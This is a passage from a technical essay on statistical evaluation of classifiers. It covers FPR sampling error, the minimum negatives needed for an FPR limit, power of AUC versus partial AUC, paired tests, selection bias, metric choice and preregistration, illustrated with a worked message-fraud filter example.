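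Suppose a researcher draws 100 negatives at random and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. One negative in 100 reaches the threshold, so the measured FPR is 1%. The true FPR is the share of the whole population of negatives that would reach it. It exceeds some value x only if none of the 100 sampled negatives came from the highest-scoring share x of the population, which has probability (1 − x)^100. This probability is 95% for x = 0.05% and 5% for x = 2.95%, so the true FPR falls between those two values nine times in ten. Model 1's TPR is the fourth root of its FPR, so nine times in ten it falls between 15% and 41%, compared with 32% at an FPR of exactly 1%.

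The table gives the same ranges for larger samples, with the measured FPR always at 1%. It leaves out the noise from the positives, which would widen every range.

| Negatives | Threshold at | True FPR, nine times in ten | TPR of Model 1 | TPR of Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.05% to 2.95% | 15% to 41% | 50.0% to 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.54% to 1.57% | 27% to 35% | 50.3% to 50.8% |
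| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.84% to 1.17% | 30% to 33% | 50.4% to 50.6% |

Model 2's TPR hardly moves, because its curve is nearly flat. The same threshold error changes the TPR much more where a curve is steep, and most ROC curves are steepest at the left edge. Intervals for the TPR therefore tend to be much wider at low FPRs than at high ones, as Macskassy, Provost and Littman (2003) point out in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*. In this example, 100 negatives are still enough to rank the models, since 41% is below 50%. If Model 2 caught only 35% of the positives, 100 negatives would not be enough to tell which model was better at an FPR of 1%.

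*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) gives a planning rule in which the 95% margin of error on the FPR is about 2√(p/n), for a target FPR of p and n negatives. For p = 1%, that is 2 percentage points with 100 negatives and 0.63 points with 1,000. As a fraction of p, the margin is 2 ÷ √(np), where np is the expected number of false positives, so the relative margin depends only on that number. Measuring an FPR to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 false positives, which means 40,000 negatives at an FPR of 1% and 400,000 at 0.1%.

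### The fewest negatives that can support a limit

An operator may want to promise, with confidence 1 − δ, that the FPR is at most α. The strictest threshold that the data can justify is just above the highest-scoring negative. The promise is false if more than a share α of all negatives score above that threshold, and for that to happen, every one of the n sampled negatives must have missed that top share. The chance is at most (1 − α)^n. Requiring it to be no more than δ gives

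n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

| FPR limit α | Fewest negatives at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small limits, the number of negatives needed is close to 3 ÷ α. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) proves this for scores of any distribution, including scores with ties, and applies it to detectors that look for defects in factory products. With 150 images of defect-free products, there is enough data for a limit of 2% but not 1%. Even a threshold above all 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, and 14% confidence that it is below 0.1%. Two of Gao's tasks ran short of negatives for the same reason. One had 69, just enough for a 5% limit, and the other had 23, too few even for 10%.

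Some authors use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error probability in each tail and so requires more cases for the same limit. *KinyaMed* (2026) uses such an interval to plan an evaluation of how often a medical system labels critical cases as routine, and it needs 368 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1%.

The minimum of 299 negatives is enough only if the threshold sits above every negative in the sample, and a threshold that strict misses more positives. The true FPR at that threshold has a median of 0.23%, where Model 1 catches 22% of the positives, compared with 32% at the 1% FPR the operator was willing to accept. Working closer to the 1% limit takes many more negatives. *KinyaMed* calculates that showing a rate is below 1% takes 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

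All these numbers depend on the negatives being independent and coming from the same source as future ones. The test cases in *KinyaMed* come from a few seed phrases, and cases that share a phrase tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases. Deng gives the same warning about images from one production batch. In Gao's hidden-instruction task, FPRs were about 20% despite limits of 10%, probably because the later negatives came from a different source.

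Even when the assumptions hold, a 95% guarantee fails one time in 20. Deng set the threshold for one detector of flaws in magnetic tiles three times, each time using a different set of 150 images of flawless tiles and a 10% limit on the FPR. On 786 other flawless tiles, the FPRs were 12.3%, 4.8% and 5.2%.

### Noise in each metric, and the size of the gap

The AUC is usually much steadier than a catch rate at one threshold. Deng tested several detectors on three random splits of the data. One detector's AUC averaged 0.974 and varied by about 0.006 between splits, while the share of small defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because there were only 33 small defects, the AUC also covered other kinds of defect, and each split changed the training images as well.

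The magnetic tile data contain a reversal that is probably noise. A transformer-based detector had a higher average AUC than a convolutional one (0.771 vs. 0.743) but caught slightly fewer defects (36.5% vs. 37.2%) at almost the same average FPR. The difference is about three of 392 defects, far less than the variation between splits.

A noisier metric can separate two models with less data if the gap between them is large enough in the region the metric measures. The table shows this for Models 1 and 2, with all metrics on a scale from 0 to 100 and standard errors for a test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The last column gives the number of cases of each class needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, if each model had its own test set.

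| Metric | Model 1 | Model 2 | Standard error for Model 1 | Cases of each class needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 80.0 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 700 |
| Average TPR up to 10% FPR | 45.0 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 900 |
| Log-space AUC, 0.1% to 10% | 33.4 | 51.1 | 2.3 | 200 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 31.6 | 50.5 | 2.9 | 240 |

The TPR at 1% is almost three times as noisy as the AUC, yet comparing the models on it takes about a third of the data, because they differ by 19 points in that TPR and only 5 points in AUC. These are large-sample approximations, and the last two rows are rough, since a sample of 240 negatives has only two or three in its top 1%. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on planning such studies, recommends simulation instead. The researcher specifies the sample size and the expected AUCs, generates perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets, analyses each as planned for the real data, and counts how often the difference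 is significant.

The table supports the complaint by Cunningham and colleagues that the TPR at a single FPR is noisier than the log-space AUC, although the difference is modest. Whether the partial AUC is also steadier, as Kravchik Taub and colleagues argue, depends on the FPR range. Model 1's average TPR up to 10% FPR is steadier than its TPR at 1% FPR. But its average TPR up to 1% FPR and its TPR at 1% FPR both have a standard error of 2.9 points, because that average uses only the noisiest part of the curve.

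The number of positives also limits statistical precision, and in many applications positives are harder to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled positives estimate a true sensitivity of 85% only to within about 8.5 points, and warns that finding 100 may be the main difficulty when violations are rare. The number needed grows quickly as a model's true recall gets closer to the target. In *KinyaMed*, demonstrating a recall above 91% takes 145 positives if the true recall is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%.

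Estimating the AUC precisely also takes many cases. In a typical medical imaging study, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), 1,000 cases are too few to narrow the confidence interval for the AUC to a width of 0.05. Many published leads in AUC are 0.02 or smaller. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 with 80% power takes a sample of about 3,509 if the scores are continuous and 9,274 if they are ratings on a short scale, assuming a correlation of 0.30 between the two tests.

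### Studies of power

The partial AUC can have more power than the full AUC even when the curves do not cross, although statisticians long assumed that discarding part of the curve wastes information in that case. *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve* (Ma, Bandos and Gur, 2015) compared the two by simulation on several families of non-crossing curves. The partial AUC had more power when the curves were close to straight lines. For more curved binormal ROC curves (binormal means that the scores of both classes follow bell curves), a wider range often had more power because the gap between the classifiers grew faster than the noise.

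Model 2 is an example of the straight-line case. Suppose a weaker version of it has TPR = 0.4 + 0.6 × f. The gap between the two shrinks steadily from 10 points at an FPR of 0% to zero at an FPR of 100%. It averages 5 points over the whole axis and 9.5 points up to an FPR of 10%. By the same approximation as in the table, detecting the difference takes about 830 cases of each class with the AUC and 430 with the partial AUC. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain partly to leaving out the straight parts of the curves, which carry little information.

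*Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (Wechsung and Konietschke, 2021) compares the full AUC with the two-way partial AUC of Yang and colleagues, which sets a ceiling on the FPR and a floor on the TPR. With 100 cases of each class and the same numerical effect in each measure, the test detected the difference 88% of the time using the partial AUC with an FPR ceiling of 80% and a TPR floor of 60%, but only 55% of the time using the full AUC. This comparison favors the partial AUC because a perfect classifier scores 0.32 on it and 1 on the full AUC, so the same numerical effect is a much larger share of its range. A fair comparison would measure the same pair of curves both ways.

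Their simulations also show that tests on a narrow FPR range can be too conservative in small samples. When the markers were equally good, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. With 30 cases of each class, it did so 4.1% of the time for the full AUC but only 0.9% of the time for the partial AUC up to an FPR of 20%. A test this conservative will also miss many real differences.

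Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, are more critical of the partial AUC. They object that comparisons of partial areas may lack power and that the result can depend strongly on the range chosen. Two of their examples point in opposite directions:

| Comparison | Cases | p-value, AUC | p-value, partial AUC up to 20% FPR |
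|---|---|---|---|
| Two tumour markers for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining | 52 positives, 117 negatives | 0.043 | below 0.001 |
| Activity of two genes in ovarian tissue | 30 positives, 23 negatives | 0.027 | 0.141 |

The partial AUC gave stronger evidence for the cancer markers and weaker evidence for the genes. In the gene study, only four or five of the 23 negatives fall in the region up to an FPR of 20%, few enough to explain the weaker evidence.

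Parodi and colleagues suggest first testing whether each curve has a regular, symmetrical shape known as proper. If neither curve departs significantly from it, they advise comparing full AUCs, even when only part of the FPR range is of interest. Curves with this shape differ in only one parameter, so the one with the larger AUC is higher everywhere, and comparing full AUCs is the more powerful way to detect the difference. But such curves never cross, and a small sample will rarely reject the proper shape even when it is wrong. A researcher who follows the procedure may therefore assume away the crossing that a comparison at low FPRs is meant to find.

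### Which test suits which question

Two classifiers tested on the same cases need a paired test, because an unusually difficult set of cases affects both of them. The choice of test should follow the question:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does one classifier have the higher AUC? | DeLong |
| Does one have the higher partial AUC, or the higher TPR at a fixed FPR? | paired bootstrap |
| Do the two ROC curves differ anywhere? | Venkatraman and Begg |

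DeLong's test, from 1988, treats the AUC as the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. Each positive gets the share of negatives that it outscores, and each negative gets the share of positives that outscore it. The spread of these shares gives the standard error of each AUC, and combining the spreads with the correlation between the two classifiers' shares gives the standard error of the difference. The test needs no simulation. *Ready to ROC?* uses it for full curves and the bootstrap for partial ones. Simulations show that the test is far too conservative when one model is the other plus an extra input.

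The paired bootstrap, as Robin and colleagues implement it, works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of positives and a new sample of negatives from the test set, each of the original size, allowing the same case to appear more than once.
2. Build both classifiers' ROC curves on this same new sample and record the difference between their partial AUCs.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the standard deviation of the differences.
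4. Divide the difference in the real data by that standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The same steps work for the TPR at a fixed FPR, but resampling cannot produce a negative that scores higher than any in the original data. With 100 negatives, the highest-scoring one appears in 63% of the new samples, and in all of these the threshold at the highest score is unchanged. The bootstrap is therefore unreliable when one or two negatives set the threshold, and more repetitions do not fix this.

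Venkatraman and Begg's 1996 test sums the absolute differences between the two classifiers' error counts over all cut-offs, so a lead at one end of the curve cannot cancel a lead at the other. This makes it useful when curves cross, because comparing whole areas is then insensitive, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note in *A non-parametric method for the comparison of partial areas under ROC curves*. The test repeatedly swaps the classifiers' ranks for randomly chosen cases to find how large the sum would be if the curves were the same. A significant result means that the curves differ somewhere, but does not identify the better classifier at any particular FPR.

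To establish a reversal, a researcher needs a significant difference in each direction, for example a higher AUC for one classifier and a higher TPR at 1% FPR for the other. Looking for a crossing on a plot with confidence intervals is riskier. Even if the interval at each FPR has 95% coverage, the whole true curve lies inside the intervals less than 95% of the time, because it can fall outside at any FPR. Macskassy and colleagues joined such intervals into bands and found that the bands completely contained new ROC curves of the same classifier less often than intended.

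### Pooling cases to reach a low FPR

Researchers who have too few negatives can pool them from different sources, as privacy researchers routinely do. By the formula above, an auditor needs about 3,000 models that were not trained on a record to measure how exposed that record is at an FPR of 0.1%. Most auditors instead train far fewer models and pool the scores of thousands of records.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that pooling changes what the TPR measures. A single threshold with an average FPR of 1% can give some records a much higher FPR and others almost none. Their correction takes each record's scores, subtracts the average among models that did not train on the record, and divides by the spread among those models, so that one threshold gives about the same FPR for every record. They compared both methods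 with a reference that used 4,096 models and measured each record separately. At an FPR of 1%, plain pooling overstated the average TPR, while the corrected version was close to the reference with as few as 64 models.

A different bias comes from the limited pool of data. Auditors commonly train each model on a random half of one collection, so the models share much of their training data and their scores vary less than those of models trained on independent data. If all the variation comes from the choice of training records, the variance is halved. By the formula in Jälkö and colleagues, an attack with a true AUC of 0.60 would then appear to have one of 0.64. Training more models does not remove this bias, because they all draw on the same collection. The simplest correction adjusts the variance by the share of the collection that each model uses, although it overcorrected on one of Jälkö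 and colleagues' datasets.

The average across records also hides the most exposed ones. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but some records reached 99.9%. To find the most exposed records with less computation, they suggest estimating an AUC for each record from the average and spread of its scores. They accept that the AUC may miss leaks that happen with low probability, and leave open how many models a reliable estimate would need.

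### The best of many models

The highest score among many candidates is usually partly luck. Suppose a team tests 20 models, all exactly as good as Model 1, on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The measured TPR at an FPR of 1% has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the largest of 20 independent normal errors averages about 1.9 standard errors. The top-scoring model will therefore appear to catch about 37% of the positives, although all 20 really catch 32%. The highest AUC will be about 0.82 instead of 0.80. With 100 models, the highest TPR will be about 39%. Tuning one model on the test set has the same effect, because each version with different settings is another candidate.

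Models tested on the same cases share some of their sampling error. The shared part shifts all their scores together, so picking the model with the highest score introduces less bias than it would if the errors were independent. If the 20 models are nearly identical, this bias is small.

Selecting the best model on each metric can also produce reversals when the models are equally good. If the errors in two metrics were unrelated, 20 equally good models would have a different winner on each metric 19 times out of 20. Real metrics share part of their noise, so the winners would differ less often, but in a large group of similar models one should still expect one model to lead on AUC and another on TPR at 0.1% FPR.

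Picking the winner on one dataset and measuring its performance on another gives an estimate with no selection bias, though it is as noisy as any other estimate from that number of cases. A team without data to spare can repeat the whole selection inside each bootstrap sample and measure how much the winner's score drops on the cases left out of that sample.

Trying several regions of one ROC curve has the same effect as trying several models. Wechsung and Konietschke compared three imaging markers for prostate cancer in 146 patients, using the full AUC and four regions with different limits. The p-value was 0.382 for the full AUC and 0.015 for the region with FPR at most 50% and TPR at least 50%. After correction for the five attempts, the smallest p-value was 0.075. They concluded that the markers deserved a new study, with the medical investigators fixing the region beforehand.

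## Choosing the metric before the results are seen

Wechsung and Konietschke could correct for trying five regions because they reported all five. Evidence from medical journals suggests that many researchers report only the attempt that came out well.

In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values, including confidence limits. Medical authors often grade AUCs by round numbers, for example calling a model acceptable above 0.7, excellent above 0.8 and outstanding above 0.9, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. A histogram of the published AUCs has thousands more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. It would be smooth if researchers ignored the cut-offs.

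The pattern remained when White and colleagues kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so researchers are probably more responsible than journal editors. White and colleagues list ways to push an AUC over a cut-off, such as removing patients who are hard to predict, changing the outcome or picking the best random seed. The histogram cannot show which of these any particular author used, and some of the excess may come from authors who left an AUC of 0.79 out of the abstract. The study covers only AUC, so it does not measure how often researchers switch metrics, though switching takes less work than refitting a model.

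### Which metrics papers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2024 conference papers and found that the choice of metric differs between fields. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% used the AUC and 33.6% used accuracy. The AUPRC appeared in 27.7% of the papers at CHIL, 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT. A language model did the counting, and people checked only a handful of papers. The survey's list of metrics did not include the partial AUC or the TPR at a fixed FPR, so it does not show how common those are.

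Flores and colleagues match metrics to decisions by asking whether the user can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of cases to flag, and whether the user knows the threshold (or the number of flags) when choosing the model.

| | User decides each case separately | User has a fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, AUPRC |
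| Threshold or number known | net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | precision or recall among the flagged cases |

They argue that most real decisions belong in the top left cell, whose metrics few papers use.

### How a late choice picks the winner

Someone who prefers Model 1 can report the AUC, and someone who prefers Model 2 can report the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Both reports are true, but a reader who sees one of them gets only the result that favors the writer's preferred model.

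Choosing the metric late can also produce a winner when neither model is better. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good models on five metrics. If the errors in the metrics were independent, the researcher's favourite would lead on at least one metric 97% of the time. Its lead would be statistically significant on at least one about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single metric. Real metrics share much of their noise, so the true figures would be lower. More test data makes these chance leads smaller, but when the curves really cross, each model leads on some metrics and more data makes those leads more certain.

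*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) measured how the results of a 2020 benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues changed with the choice of datasets, metric, treatment of missing results and way of combining results into one ranking. Almost every method ranked best under some combination of these choices and worst under another. The metric and the datasets accounted for much of the variation.

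A metric can also change whether a result looks like a success. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that predicted how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first.

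### A procedure in seven steps

The following order puts every choice that could favour one model before the step that reveals which model it favours.

1. Name the decision and who bears each error. A false alarm may cost a reviewer two minutes or cost a patient an operation, and the person who pays for a miss is often somebody else.
2. Work out the operating region from the prevalence, the number of cases and the number of flags that staff can handle. If nothing limits the number of flags, use the error costs instead, with the formula for m.
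3. Name one primary metric and its exact range. "Partial AUC" is not specific enough, because the ranking can change with the limit.
4. Check that the test set has enough negatives and positives for that metric, using the minimum-negatives formula for the FPR limit and a simulation for the comparison.
5. Set the thresholds on data that played no part in training or testing.
6. Write down which model wins if the curves cross inside the region, and how small a difference counts as a tie.
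7. Run the test, and report the full ROC curves and the AUCs along with the primary metric.

The last step helps readers whose operating region is different. It also makes it harder to hide a badly chosen region.

### The procedure applied to a message filter

Suppose a messaging service handles a million messages a day, of which 0.1% are attempts at fraud, and its staff can review 5,000 flagged messages a day. The recipient loses money when the classifier misses a fraud attempt, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and delays an honest message.

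There are 1,000 fraudulent messages and 999,000 honest ones, so the review queue is full when

1,000 × TPR + 999,000 × FPR = 5,000.

Since the TPR is between 0 and 1, the FPR must be between 0.40% and 0.50% for any classifier. The team can work this out before training anything. A sensible primary metric is the share of fraudulent messages caught with 5,000 reviews, and the team could also name a range of 2,000 to 10,000 reviews to allow for changes in staffing.

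| With 5,000 reviews a day | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.47% | 0.45% |
| Fraudulent messages caught | 262 (26%) | 502 (50%) |
| Honest messages flagged | 4,738 | 4,498 |
| Precision | 5.2% | 10.0% |

Choosing by AUC would mean picking Model 1 and missing 240 more frauds a day. This comparison doesn't depend on how the two errors are weighted, because both models use all 5,000 reviews, so the one that catches more frauds must also flag fewer honest messages. Flores and colleagues prove more generally that when the number of flags is fixed, precision, recall and net benefit all rank models the same way.

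The relative harm of a missed fraud and a false alarm does matter when deciding whether to use all 5,000 reviews. Model 2 catches 500 frauds in its first 500 reviews and about two more in the other 4,500. Those 4,500 reviews are worthwhile only if missing one fraud is at least as bad as about 2,000 false alarms. A team that always uses its full review capacity can waste most of its staff's time.

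A test set of 1,000 frauds and 20,000 honest messages would be enough. By the same approximation as in the sampling section, it gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 points, and the gap here is 24 points. The frauds would be harder to collect than the honest messages, because a random sample would need a million messages to include 1,000 frauds. The team would probably use frauds that customers had reported, which may be easier or harder to detect than the rest.

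The threshold also needs some margin. If the team uses 20,000 separate honest messages to set a threshold for an FPR of 0.45%, the true FPR will be roughly 0.36% to 0.54%, or about 3,600 to 5,400 false alarms a day. A team that aims exactly at the limit will overfill the queue about half the time. To avoid this, it can choose a slightly stricter threshold or, if messages can wait until the evening, rank the day's messages and review the top 5,000.

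The rule for crossing curves might be to choose the model that catches more frauds at every capacity from 2,000 to 10,000 reviews a day, if there is one. If the curves cross in that range, the choice would be the model that catches more at 5,000 reviews, unless the difference is below 6 points, in which case it would be the model that uses less compute. The curves for models 1 and 2 cross only at about 88,000 reviews a day, so the first part of the rule applies.

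### Should the AUC be the default?

Most evaluators know less than this team does about how a model will be used, so many report the AUC. In *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticised this practice for models that predict outcomes such as reoffending or dropping out of school. They argued that the AUC can hide policy choices behind a technical measure, that it disagrees with accuracy, that it becomes noisier when one class is rare, and that officials treat a single AUC value as proof of a good model.

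Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, replied that most of these faults come from relying on any single metric. As they argue, disagreement with accuracy is weak evidence against the AUC, since accuracy has worse problems when positives are rare. They are wrong that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval, because accuracy is a proportion and the standard binomial formulas apply.

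Baker and colleagues agree that a metric for one threshold may be more natural when the user will work at one threshold. But they see four situations where performance over a range matters more:

- People treat the score as advice and weigh it differently from case to case.
- The data change after deployment, so performance near the planned threshold matters as well as performance at it.
- An organisation has several interventions, each with its own threshold.
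- Someone later sets different thresholds for different groups to make the system fairer.

They recommend the partial AUC where only some thresholds are plausible. These are good reasons to average over a range, but they support the full AUC only if nearly all thresholds are plausible. In the message example, the FPR could rise tenfold, to 4.5%, and Model 2 would still be better. Model 1 would have the higher full AUC because 91% of the metric's weight is on FPRs above 8.7%, which would mean more than 87,000 false alarms a day.

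Baker and colleagues also claim that AUCs are safe to compare across datasets, because guessing always scores 0.5. The privacy experiments by Golbari and colleagues are a counterexample, because changing the attacker's pool of images raised LiRA's AUC but lowered its TPR at a very low FPR. The difficulty of the negatives changes even though the chance level stays the same.

The AUC is a reasonable main metric for a study that compares general methods without a particular application in mind. Once the evaluator can state a prevalence and a review capacity, or even a rough cost ratio, there seems to be little reason to keep it as the default.

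### Medical guidance, including advice against the partial AUC

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures for models that support medical decisions. It first appeared as a preprint, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). The preprint recommends reporting four things:

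- the AUC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit;
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition.

Net benefit starts from the probability t at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The formula is

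net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is the prevalence times the net value from the section on error costs. At 1% prevalence and a t of 10%, Model 2 has a net benefit of 0.0050 and Model 1 has 0.0021. Van Calster and colleagues plot net benefit over a range of t that doctors consider reasonable. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%.

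Van Calster and colleagues advise against the partial AUC. They see no basis in decision theory for setting a minimum sensitivity, because the threshold it implies depends on the prevalence and the specificity. They add that the partial AUC loses the AUC's simple interpretation and mixes up how well a model separates patients with how useful it is.

Model 1 illustrates the first objection. At 1% prevalence, operating it at 90% sensitivity minimizes expected harm if a miss is as bad as 289 false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the same is true if a miss is as bad as 26. Two clinics that both require 90% sensitivity may therefore be weighing misses against false alarms very differently without knowing it.

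For a doctor who decides about one patient at a time, this is a good argument for stating t instead of a minimum sensitivity. The argument is weaker when staff can review only a limited number of flags, as in the message example, because that limit stays the same however harmful a miss is. Even then, the share of positive cases caught within the limit is a more direct measure than the partial AUC. The partial AUC makes most sense when the limit is uncertain and its plausible values cover the chosen range.

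Van Calster and colleagues also think that ROC plots add little to the AUC and a measure of usefulness. An ROC plot does add something when the curves cross, but a plot of net benefit over the plausible range of t would also show a change in which classifier is best, along with the misclassification costs at which it happens.

Reporting guidelines are less specific about metrics. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items in a 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers have to explain their cut-offs and distinguish those set in advance from exploratory ones, as the 2015 version already required (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*). They also have to report the intended sample size, the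 registration number, where to find the protocol, and whether the data match the population that will take the test. No item requires them to name a primary metric or justify choosing it, so they could follow the whole checklist and still choose the metric after seeing the results.

A checklist also cannot make researchers plan ahead. In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for sample size, registration and protocol are blank.

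### Preregistration for machine learning

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting or analysing the data. Medical trials have long had to be preregistered, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance to prevent what they call "performance hacking". *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration and proposes that they should. It acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress.

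Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage form for prediction studies. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, how they will build the test set, the metrics and any thresholds those metrics need. After training but before testing, they describe the final model, say whether they have already looked at the test data, and list any changes to the first stage. The second stage lets researchers learn from the training data while disclosing what they changed.

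The researchers tried the form with six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. The form made them choose between classification and regression. Without it, several would probably have tried both and kept whichever looked better. One wanted to register both, which would have needed a rule for deciding between them. Another said it is hard to know the best metric in advance. When asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing, half described steps that involved going back to the test data. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the researchers had to remind students to commit to their choices, so it shows how the form works in practice but not whether it makes results more reliable.

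Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, similarly proposes preregistering behavioural experiments on language models. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The proposal covers evaluation metrics and decision thresholds as well as hypotheses. It also allows conditional rules such as "if the pilot shows this, we will do that", which have the same form as the rule for crossing curves.

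Vaccaro answers several objections to preregistration that also apply to classifier comparisons. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary, not pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Researchers could also explore first and register the winning version afterwards, so the form requires them to disclose their pilot tests. They can still lie, but at greater risk. If any single registered version seems arbitrary, researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining them. For two classifiers, that could mean registering three FPR limits and reporting the results at all of them.

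*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, includes an entry for whether developers published their design before building the evaluation. Designers can favour a model through their choice of test cases as well as the metric, so it is useful to publish the design before building the evaluation, rather than just before seeing the results.

The evidence that preregistration works comes mostly from other fields. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results. Hofman and colleagues point out that part of this difference may exist because careful researchers are more likely to preregister. White and colleagues add that published protocols do not fully prevent important changes to the analysis. Still, a fixed plan makes an unwelcome result harder to leave out. For example, Gao reported that the specially trained refusal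 monitor failed at the 5% budget, a result that a researcher free to pick the budget afterwards could have omitted.

### What a plan made in advance cannot fix

A team can preregister the wrong region of the ROC curve. Suppose the messaging service had copied an FPR limit of 10% from another study and registered the TPR at that point as its primary metric. Model 1 would win, 56.2% to 55.0%, and the team would have followed its preregistration. But an FPR of 10% means about 100,000 false alarms a day, 20 times what the staff can review. Hofman and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can register a metric that is a poor proxy for success in real use, or a test set that does not represent real use.

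The prevalence can change after the plan is written. If a wave of attacks raised it to 1%, there would be 10,000 fraudulent messages a day. With 5,000 reviews, Model 2 would catch 5,000 of them with no false alarms, and Model 1 would catch about 2,300 at an FPR of 0.27%. At its old threshold, Model 1 would flag about 7,300 messages a day, more than the team could review. A metric defined by the number of reviews adjusts to the new prevalence, but TPR at a fixed FPR does not.

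The costs can change as well. If the service later replaced its reviewers with an automated second check that could handle 200,000 messages a day, Model 1 would catch 668 frauds and Model 2 would catch 600. Model 2 was the right choice for the original use, but the team would now have to switch to Model 1. If the team had published the full ROC curves, it could use them to see which model was now better, as long as the messages had not changed.
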